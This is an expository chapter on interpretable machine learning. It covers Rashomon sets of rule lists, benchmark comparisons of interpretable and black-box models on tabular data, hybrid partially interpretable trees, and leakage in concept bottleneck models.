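Different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) adapts CORELS to find every rule list whose error is within epsilon of the best. The adapted algorithm discards a partial list only if the lower bound on its error exceeds that limit.

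With 64 candidate conditions and at most two rules plus a default, there are about 33,000 possible rule lists for the COMPAS records. The best one misclassified 34.8% of the training cases.

| Epsilon | Rule lists in the set |
|---|---|
| 9 percentage points | 5,679 |
| 10 percentage points | 11,446 |
| 15 percentage points | 23,354 |

These counts overstate the number of good lists. Predicting "no new crime" for everyone has an error of 44.8%, so at a margin of 10 points the set includes thousands of lists that are no better than this constant prediction. But even at a margin of one point, for 29% of people at least one list in the set gives a different prediction from the best list. Switching from the best list to a single other list can change the prediction for 11% of people.

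Mata and colleagues also print two lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%:

```
IF any juvenile felonies AND charged with a felony               THEN predict a new crime
ELSE IF no juvenile misdemeanours AND more than 3 prior offences  THEN predict a new crime
ELSE                                                             predict no new crime

IF male AND any juvenile crimes              THEN predict a new crime
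ELSE IF aged 18 to 20 AND no prior offences  THEN predict a new crime
ELSE                                         predict no new crime
```

The two lists give different predictions for 32.5% of people. Each has a condition that is easy to misread. The first counts prior offences only for people with no juvenile misdemeanours, and the second predicts a new crime for some young people because they have no prior offences.

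Models can disagree this much only because the outcome is hard to predict. When two yes/no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model were wrong about 2% of people, any two models with error rates within one percentage point of that could disagree about at most 6%.

Rashomon sets are larger for rule sets. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) explored Rashomon sets with up to 100 million members. They also use branch and bound, and their lower bound is the false alarms so far plus the penalty for the rules.

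Listing every good rule set is often too slow, so Ciaperoni and colleagues also estimate how many there are. They divide the possible rule sets at random into many cells and count the good ones in one cell. If one of 1,024 cells contains 97 good rule sets, there are probably about 99,000 in total. As with rule lists, a high count doesn't mean that there are as many different explanations. They say that complete lists contain a lot of redundancy. The accuracies in their COMPAS example range from 56% to 65%, which is a wide spread for rule sets described as "near-equal".

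Counting the models in the Rashomon set makes less sense for sparse linear models. A coefficient can usually change from 1.2 to 1.21 with almost no effect on the error, so the set is infinite. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) lists methods for studying particular properties of the set for linear models without constructing the set. If two columns are identical, for instance, the useful result would be that either column's coefficient can be zero in a model with the best possible fit.

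Exact enumeration of rule-based models still scales poorly as the margin, the number of candidate rules and the permitted number of rules grow. The results also depend on binarisation, since the set can only contain lists built from the binarised features. *ArborEnum* (2026) removes this limitation for decision trees by enumerating them over continuous features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a variant of a tree method whose output is guaranteed to include every good rule list up to a chosen depth. For falling rule lists, *Falling Trees* (2026) found no earlier method and built an approximate one that samples rules at random and keeps the lists that are good enough.

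### Is the displayed model arbitrary?

Breiman argued that explanations from a single model are unreliable, even if the model is readable, like a decision tree. If thousands of rule lists fit the data about equally well, the explanation from the one shown may seem arbitrary.

This objection fails when an applicant wants to know why the lender refused her. The displayed model made the decision, so it shows the actual reason, even if the lender could have used many other models. The objection is much stronger against a criminologist who concludes from the first COMPAS list above that the type of charge drives reoffending, because the second list predicts almost as well without that feature.

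The applicant may also complain that an equally accurate model would have approved her. A correct explanation of the model doesn't answer this, because she is objecting to the choice of model.

The usual reply is that experts can choose from the whole set of models. Vidal and Ferry agree that showing practitioners a single model is often not enough. Choosing works well in cases like the two FasterRisk scores for breast lesions, where a radiologist can use her medical knowledge to pick one with almost no loss in measured accuracy.

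But nobody can read 100 million rule sets, so experts need software that narrows them down. Vidal and Ferry describe two methods. One lists sparse trees from best to worst and can stop early, and the other maps the trade-offs between accuracy, sparsity and stability for rule sets. The choice may also be narrower than the counts suggest. Mata and colleagues measured the gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to commit a new crime. Among lists within one percentage point of the best, the smallest gap was about 0.10. Reducing it to 0.02 required considering lists within seven points of the best.

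An expert's approval doesn't make a model causal. Doctors who rejected every pneumonia model with a negative coefficient for asthma might still accept one with a negative coefficient for chronic lung disease, a pattern the original project overlooked. If experts choose the model that best matches their beliefs, they can't treat its coefficients as evidence for those beliefs. A dishonest developer could also exploit this choice by picking the model whose reasons seem most acceptable.

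The Rashomon set is more useful for finding out which predictions depend on which list is chosen. Mata and colleagues found that some lists in the set disagree with the others less than the best list does, so a court could use one of those instead. The court could also check how many good lists agree about a particular defendant, and give the prediction less weight if they are divided.

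## How accurate these models are on tabular data

A lender with two equally accurate models can choose the one people can read. The choice is harder if the readable model is less accurate, as many researchers assume it will be. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

For structured data with meaningful features, she writes, "there is often no significant difference in performance" after preprocessing between complex classifiers and much simpler ones. Her examples of simple classifiers are logistic regression and rule lists. Her examples of complex ones are deep neural networks, random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) and boosted trees (small trees added up in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it).

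The preprocessing condition matters a great deal. Suppose default risk depends only on age, and the youngest and oldest borrowers both default often.

| Age | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| 25 to 69 | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| 70 or over | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Logistic regression has one coefficient for age, so its predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily with age. Here the effects at the youngest and oldest ages roughly cancel out, leaving a coefficient near zero and an AUC of about 50%. Boosted trees can find the cut-offs at 25 and 70 and reach 65%. But if the developer replaces age with the yes/no features "under 25" and "70 or over", logistic regression also reaches 65%.

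### The New York power grid

Rudin bases her view partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved more when the team interpreted the results and reworked the data, which corrected faults in the dataset and exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. The team's most accurate predictors were sparse models that used meaningful features developed over several rounds.

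In this project, accuracy depended more on how people built the features than on which algorithm they chose. A readable model can help with that work, because people can trace an odd coefficient to a fault in the data. Rudin therefore objects that most benchmarks compare algorithms on a fixed table. She argues that the usual trade-off between interpretability and accuracy can even reverse, because people can use a model they understand to improve the data, which then improves the predictions.

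The case is weaker evidence that simple algorithms are as good as complex ones, because boosted trees can also use a well-built feature and might have matched the sparse models on the final data. Measuring the benefit of readability itself would require a second team to rework the same data using only a black-box model as a guide.

Rudin's other examples include COMPAS, whose accuracy a short rule list matched, and a 2018 FICO competition. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the FICO data, and one she had worked on won a prize. Rudin advocates interpretable models and chose these few cases herself, so broader benchmarks are a useful check.

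### What benchmarks show

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It left out black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model instead. Nine of the methods predict numbers and seven predict classes, with four types of model in both groups. The classification methods include logistic regression and decision trees but no rule lists or decision sets.

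On the 79 classification datasets, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had a slight advantage. An EBM adds up a curve for each feature, like the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did worst, and the other methods' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Properties of a dataset, such as its size or how well its best single feature separates the classes, didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Billa and colleagues therefore advise developers to try several methods.

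The ranking was much clearer for predicting numbers, with EBMs near the top and linear models near the bottom. The lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression but was not significantly less accurate, so the main disadvantage of linear models in that comparison was their straight-line form rather than their sparsity.

Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues concentrated on models that add up curves, so their conclusion may not apply to point scores or rules.

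In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) compared several readable models with a black box, XGBoost, which is a popular implementation of boosted trees. They split each of six datasets into training and test data 1,000 times and averaged the AUCs.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | FlagGAM | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| High incomes | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
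| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

Logistic regression was behind XGBoost on every dataset, by 0.033 on average. The gap was largest for German credit, at 0.057.

Zhao and Welsch's method, FlagGAM, automates roughly what the developer did with age in the example above. It looks for at most one low and one high cut-off in each numerical feature, turns them into yes/no features and adds up their contributions. FlagGAM closes a little over a third of the average gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, and EBMs close about two thirds. Neither FlagGAM nor the EBMs used combinations of features in these tests, so much of the gap comes from how logistic regression handles single features, which a developer can often fix. Nobody reworked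 the tables by hand, so the benchmark can't show whether a person who knew banking could have closed the rest.

Rule lists have done worse in recent benchmarks. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared rule learners with other classifiers on 30 datasets. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) used 42 datasets from another collection and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Macro-F1 penalises a model that ignores a rare class, even if its overall accuracy is high.

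| Method | Accuracy, 30 datasets | Macro-F1, 42 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6% | 77.8% |
| Boosted trees (best version tested) | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| EBM | not tested | 77.9% |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| CART, a greedy decision tree | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| NeuRules, a rule list that learns its own cut-offs | 79.3% | 65.8% |
| SamRuLe | 70.5% | not tested |
| CORELS | not tested | 65.9% |

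Logistic regression was about five points behind the best black box in both benchmarks. The rule lists were 7 to 16 points behind in the first and about 13 in the second. NeuRules may have done so much better than SamRuLe on the 30 datasets because it learns the cut-offs, but on the 42 datasets it did no better than CORELS, which needs the developer to supply them. Neither benchmark included the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose AUC in the original tests was one to three points below a random forest's.

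These gaps are hard to interpret. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran both benchmarks to test their own new methods. They also don't report the size of the logistic regression models, which may have too many features for a person to read. The gap also depends on the amount of data. Among 20 methods, logistic regression had an average rank of 5.7 on datasets with up to 1,000 training cases, but worse than 8.8 on larger ones.

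The second paper also includes results from TabArena, a collection of prediction problems. On its 30 yes/no problems, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.850 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. The average gap of 0.033 is the same as in Zhao and Welsch's tests. The strongest black boxes may now be tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. The paper's main results don't include one, so the gap to the best current black box could be larger.

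Rule-based models do better when they add up many weighted rules. FLARE, the method proposed in the second paper, combines eight models of 120 rules each and reached a macro-F1 of 77.7%, about the same as a random forest. A version with 33 rules on average reached 74.0%, about the same as logistic regression. Much of the extra accuracy therefore comes from using more rules, which makes the reason for a prediction longer. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that the weights mattered more than the rules themselves. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every earlier gradient-trained rule learner they tested.

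On fixed tables, logistic regression usually scores a few points below the best black boxes and short rule lists score lower still, while EBMs come close. These results are less favourable to point scores and rules than a quick reading of Rudin's claim suggests, but they don't refute it, because the claim is about well-prepared data.

### Accuracy outside the benchmark

A model may also be less accurate in practice than on a benchmark because people enter features incorrectly. Rudin points out that mistakes are likely on a form as long as the one for COMPAS. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one error is 73%. For a score with five features, it is 5%. Not every error changes a prediction, but a large model can lose some of its benchmark advantage this way.

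Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. On the German credit data, the first proposal would still let a lender use XGBoost if regulators treated its 0.023 lead over the EBM as a real difference. The second would make the lender publish the EBM's result, and customers could then ask whether such a small gain justified losing a readable model.

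### Why noisy data favour simple models

Another reason to expect accurate simple models is theoretical and starts from noise, which here means that people with the same features can have different outcomes. Loan defaults are noisy because borrowers may lose their jobs or fall ill after the lender records their features.

Suppose a complex model captures the true pattern of defaults exactly, and a simple rule predicts differently for 10% of borrowers. Without noise, the rule is wrong about those 10% and the complex model is never wrong. Now suppose chance events reverse the outcome for 30% of all borrowers.

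```
complex model:  30% errors
simple rule:    90% * 30%  +  10% * 70%  =  34% errors
```

When noise reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complex model's accuracy advantage over the simple rule shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. In general, this advantage equals the share of borrowers on whom the models disagree, multiplied by 1 - 2 × the share of reversed outcomes. Noise makes both models less accurate, but it reduces the complex model's accuracy more.

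The complex model also has to learn from noisy records. If it makes a separate prediction for a group of five borrowers, there is a 16% chance that most of their recorded outcomes are misleading. A simple rule covers hundreds of borrowers at once, so noise affects it much less.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr made part of this argument precise in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They showed that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model with similar accuracy exists. The main assumption is that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A Rashomon set that contains a complex model and everything near it must then also contain a simple model.

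Semenova and colleagues later explained how noise could produce large Rashomon sets, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023).

1. Noise makes the outcomes vary more, so a model's measured loss varies more from one sample of cases to another.
2. Models then generalise worse, which means that they perform much better on the training data than on new cases.
3. The developer notices this and switches to a simpler family of models.
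4. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models performs nearly as well as the best one.

They demonstrated the last step on 19 datasets. They also proved that adding noise to the features increases this fraction for ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues further that if many models in the simpler family are good and they differ enough from one another, an even simpler family probably contains a good model too.

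The theory does not guarantee a model as simple as a five-line rule list, because "simpler" could just mean a polynomial of a lower degree. Rudin also acknowledges that accurate simple models may be hard to find even where they exist. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) notes that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise.

Noisy data don't guarantee that a particular simple method will do well. In Zhao and Welsch's tests, German credit was the hardest dataset to predict, even for XGBoost, but it also had the largest gap between XGBoost and logistic regression. The gap was smallest for breast cancer, where XGBoost made almost no ranking errors. A developer with noisy data therefore still needs to compare simple methods with more complex ones. Results from six datasets can't refute a theory about which models exist, though, since another simple model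 might do better on the credit data.

### Letting rules decide only some cases

A lender that doesn't want to give up accuracy can let a readable model decide some cases and pass the rest to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, developed such hybrids for decision trees, after other researchers had built them from linear models and rules. The readable part also determines which cases to pass on, so anyone can see why a particular case went to the black box. One version of the objective is:

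```
minimise   share of cases misclassified + lambda * (share of cases passed on)
```

Suppose a lender has a rule list and a black box, and has counted the errors each would make among 1,000 borrowers.

| Line of the list | Borrowers | Errors if the line decides | Errors if the black box decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF missed a payment THEN predict default | 200 | 20 | 16 |
| ELSE IF owns a home THEN predict repayment | 500 | 25 | 20 |
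| ELSE predict repayment | 300 | 90 | 45 |

With lambda at 0.05, passing 100 borrowers to the black box adds the same penalty as five errors. Passing on the first rule's borrowers would prevent 4 errors but add a penalty equal to 10 errors, so the lender uses the rule for them. The lender also uses the second rule, because passing on its borrowers would prevent 5 errors but add a penalty equal to 25. The lender does pass on the 300 borrowers in the last line, because the black box prevents 45 errors there for a penalty equal to 15.

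| Model | Borrowers with a readable reason | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list alone | 100% | 13.5% |
| Hybrid | 70% | 9.0% |
| Black box alone | 0% | 8.1% |

The hybrid keeps most of the black box's accuracy advantage and gives 70% of borrowers a readable reason, so its coverage is 70%. The developer can adjust the balance between accuracy and coverage by changing lambda. If lambda were above 0.15, for example, the rule list would decide every case.

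Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building hybrid trees on 15 real datasets. The first searches for the best hybrid, the second takes the black box into account while growing the tree, and the third grows an ordinary tree and then chooses which leaves pass their cases to the black box. On average, their error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so a developer can usually convert an existing tree into a hybrid. The differences reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently better. The more elaborate methods helped on artificial data in which the black box was much more accurate for some cases than for others.

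In a test on bird photographs, a hybrid tree used named properties of the birds as features and made at most eight checks per photograph. The tree classified 57% of the photographs itself and left the rest to a black-box model. Together, the two were as accurate as a model that used a neural network with 60,000 parameters to predict the species from the named properties.

When the readable rules decide a case, they give the exact reason for the decision. The cases left to the black box are not a random sample. In the lender's example, the black box misclassifies 15% of the borrowers it receives and the rules misclassify 6% of the others, so the borrowers who get no readable reason are also more likely to get a wrong decision.

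## Images and text: predicting through named concepts

A loan officer can assess each column in the lender's table, such as "missed a payment", separately. Photographs and medical reports have no such columns. Rudin and colleagues call them raw data because a single pixel or word isn't useful on its own, and they acknowledge that neural networks currently have an advantage there. To build a readable model for photographs or reports, a developer first needs features that people can understand.

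### Pixels, word counts and embeddings

Suppose a classifier for bird photographs consists of one rule:

```
IF pixel 4,012 is bright    THEN predict gull
ELSE                        predict crow
```

A model that checks only whether pixel 4,012 is bright is as sparse as possible, and anyone can apply it. But a person cannot judge whether that is a good reason for a prediction, because the number identifies only a position, and what appears there varies between photographs. The pixel might show a white wing in one photograph, but if the bird had moved slightly to the left, it would show sky. Pixels are more meaningful when every image has the same layout. On a scanned form, for example, a dark patch in a fixed place can mean that someone ticked a box.

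Text is easier, because a word such as "fracture" means much the same thing wherever it appears. A simple way to turn text into a table is to count how often each word occurs, but this discards word order. The reports "fracture, no effusion" and "effusion, no fracture" contain the same three words, so any model based on word counts makes the same prediction for both patients. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would separate the two reports, because only the second contains "no fracture". It would still miss the negation in "no sign of a fracture" and would add many columns.

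An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. It can capture word order, or the presence of a bird anywhere in a picture, but its individual entries usually have no plain meaning. If the network's last step is a weighted sum, a developer could rotate the embedding, as in the example of the lender's late payments and other loans, and adjust the weights to keep every prediction the same. The predictions therefore don't require any one entry to represent a property such as "black wings".

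### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network, g, first scores each concept on a human-written list, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill". A second, usually much simpler classifier, f, then predicts the label from those scores alone.

```
concept scores = g(image)
prediction     = f(concept scores)
```

The concepts replace the lender's columns as inputs, so f could be a point score, a rule list or a decision set. For medical reports, a concept could be "the doctor found a fracture", which would be false for a report that says "no fracture".

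Researchers had built models of this kind by 2009, but neural networks that predicted the label directly from the image soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method. The developer takes an ordinary neural network, gives one layer one unit per concept, and trains each unit to predict its concept. The training images need concept labels as well as the final label, but new images don't need any labels.

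Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

```
independent:  g minimises the concept loss
              f minimises the label loss, given the true concepts

sequential:   g minimises the concept loss
              f minimises the label loss, given the scores from g

joint:        g and f together minimise
              label loss + lambda * concept loss
```

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, but in use f receives g's imperfect scores. Sequential training fits f to g's scores, so f can adjust for g's errors. Joint training also changes g's scores to improve f's predictions. Lambda determines how strongly the scores must still match the concepts, and when it is zero the model is an ordinary neural network.

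### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the root mean square error for the knee grades, which measures the typical error but weights large errors more heavily.

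| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On knees, the concept models did at least as well as the standard network. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' rates were over six points higher. The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues tried to recover the attributes from weighted sums of its units. This worked less well than training for the attributes from the start, as the 9.3% in the last column shows.

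An attribute error of 3.4% still means nearly four wrong attributes per photograph. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. The label "black wings" therefore means that the bird belongs to a species people usually labelled as having black wings. A network could predict this label correctly by recognising the species from its shape, without using the wings.

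The second step, f, was also harder to read than the lender's models. For birds, f was a logistic regression, but it had 22,400 coefficients, one for each combination of 112 attributes and 200 species. For knees, f was a small neural network.

Koh and colleagues also tested the effect of changing backgrounds. They pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and a different kind for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept models were trained on each attribute against many backgrounds and were less likely to associate it with any one of them. This benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing, and an error of 48% is still high.

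### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that the model has scored a blemish on the X-ray as a bone spur, she can correct that score and let f recompute the grade. Researchers call this a concept intervention. She can also use it to check whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if the joint space had looked normal. Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments found such counterfactual questions hard to answer by reading a model, but here f computes the answer.

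Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped substantially with birds, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours. No radiologists or birdwatchers took part, and the bird results assume that people never misjudge an attribute.

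The independent model benefited most from corrections, because its f had learned from true concepts. For a joint knee model with a low lambda of 0.01, replacing the scores with true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network in the second step with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, and they couldn't explain why.

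An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept and leaves the patient unchanged. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

### When a score carries more than its name

Correcting a concept's score can make a prediction worse because of leakage, meaning that the score carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a model has to tell four equally common species apart using only the concept "black wings".

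| Species | Black wings? | Concept score | Prediction from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.95 | Crow |
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.85 | Blackbird |
| Dove | No | 0.15 | Dove |
| Swan | No | 0.05 | Swan |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "yes", the network gets the concept right for every bird. Someone who knew only whether the wings were black could name the right species at most half the time. But the classifier is always right because it can use the exact scores, for example by predicting a crow above 0.9. The explanation for a crow prediction is "black wings", which blackbirds also have. If a user confirms that a blackbird's wings are black by setting the score to 1, the prediction changes to a crow.

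Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a score reveals about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the information needed to identify the label. The result is a number between 0 and 1. In the bird example, we can count the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question that is equally likely to go either way. Identifying one of the four species takes two bits. The true concept supplies one bit and the score supplies both:

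```
concept-task leakage = (information in score - information in true concept)
                       / information needed for the label
                     = (2 - 1) / 2  =  0.5
```

They also measure interconcept leakage, which occurs when the scores for two concepts give more information about each other than the true concepts do. For instance, the score for "black wings" might also indicate the colour of the bill.

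Leakage could be dangerous in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The score for aggressiveness might also encode signs of spread, so a doctor who corrected that score would change this information too.

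### How researchers found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a classifier that received the true value of the same concept. A model that used only the concept shouldn't do much better than that classifier.

| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
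|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Classifier given the true concepts | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error was much lower than the true value of a single concept would allow, whichever concept it used. It did nearly as well with one concept as with all ten, so its single score must have carried far more information than the concept it was named after.

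Training the network without the final label doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used sequential training to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all fours and fives from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", and a classifier given only those answers would be right 50% of the time. A classifier given the network's concept scores was right 69% of the time. Some digits look more like a four than others and get slightly different scores, so the scores contain information about the digit's shape.

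Missing concepts make the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes/no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were true. A classifier given only two of the concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third determines the label whenever the first two disagree. A joint model with only two of the concepts reached 0.999, evidently because its scores for those two also encoded the third. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn that concept.

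Ordinary accuracy figures can't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on an artificial table, and both predicted about 99% of the concepts and labels correctly. When all the concept scores were replaced with the true concepts, one model was as accurate as a classifier trained on those concepts, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate.

### Why a simple second step can cause leakage

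Parisini and colleagues found four main causes of leakage: a low lambda, scores that can hold more detail than the concepts, missing concepts, and a second step too simple for the task. The last matters most for readable models, because developers keep the second step simple so that people can read it.

Suppose the correct label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of true yes/no concepts with a single cut-off cannot compute this label. But joint training could produce the following scores.

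| Concepts present | Scores | Total | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| One | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the rule "predict yes if the total is at least 1.2" is always right. The network has already computed part of the prediction by lowering both scores when both concepts are present, even though the second step looks like a simple point score.

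When Parisini and colleagues gave models with a weighted sum a task that no weighted sum could solve, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. A high lambda usually didn't compensate. Using another readable model, such as a rule list, might be a better remedy. A rule list can compute "exactly one" from true concepts in three rules, so the task could be solved without the network distorting the scores.

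### Reducing leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no" before the second step. In the four-bird example, the classifier could then no longer tell crows from blackbirds. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models that combine rounding with independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) nevertheless says that a weaker form of leakage can occur with yes/no concepts. The network's mistakes can carry information, for example if it wrongly answers "no" mostly for blackbirds. A classifier trained on the network's answers could exploit this pattern, unlike one trained on the true concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

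Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty for each concept:

```
penalty = (raw score - target)^2

target = 3 if the concept is present, -3 if it is absent
```

The penalty pulls the scores of crows and blackbirds towards the same number. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences. The fixed targets also make interventions clearer. In ordinary models, a concept doesn't determine a unique score, so Koh and colleagues had to insert a high or low score taken from the training data. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and correct than existing alternatives.

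None of these remedies can supply a missing concept. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from two real datasets and trained classifiers on the true values of the rest. Accuracy fell from 100% to 84% for identifying bird species and from nearly 100% to 84% for telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. A concept model without leakage would lose a similar amount of accuracy. They recommend testing how well the true concepts predict the label before building a concept model. If even a complex classifier can't predict it well and no more concepts are available, they advise against using a concept model.

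Other designs allow more leakage to gain accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird attributes barely changed such a model's accuracy. This suggests its accuracy comes largely from information outside the named attributes.

Leakage scores can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found a concept-task leakage of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but this was because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

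### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. When models were trained to identify birds from only 22 attributes, an independent model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the attributes almost as well.

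Models with so many extra units often ignore corrections to their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by adding an extra label loss to the training objective, computed with all concept scores replaced by their true values, so the classifier has to learn to use the true concepts. With this term, correcting attributes raised the leaky model's accuracy further.

He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and without the new term the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that, by the usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable.

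This shows that corrections can still be useful despite leakage, but not that the named concepts explain the predictions. Five named concepts with large weights can contribute less in total than 500 unnamed units with small weights. If each concept contributed 2 points and each unnamed unit contributed 0.1, the concepts would contribute 10 points and the unnamed units 50.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. I think this confuses two gaps that Sullivan distinguishes in her work on idealisation, one between the model and the world and the other between the explanation and the model. A model that uses only 22 true attributes gives a poor account of birds, but those attributes fully determine its prediction. In the leaky model, the named attributes leave out part of the computation. The hybrid trees of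 Schwartz and colleagues also use a black box to gain accuracy, but they show which cases the black box decides, whereas the leaky model's unnamed units can influence every case.

A birdwatcher who wants to identify the right species and can correct a few attributes should probably still prefer the leaky model, but a patient can't get the full reason for a decision from such a model.

### What still can't be read

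Even without leakage, people can read only the second step, from concepts to prediction. If a model predicts severe arthritis because of bone spurs, nobody can follow how the network found the bone spurs. A radiologist can check the X-ray for them, which she couldn't do with an entry of an embedding. But she has to check each image, because a correct answer on one doesn't show that the network relies on the right features of the image.

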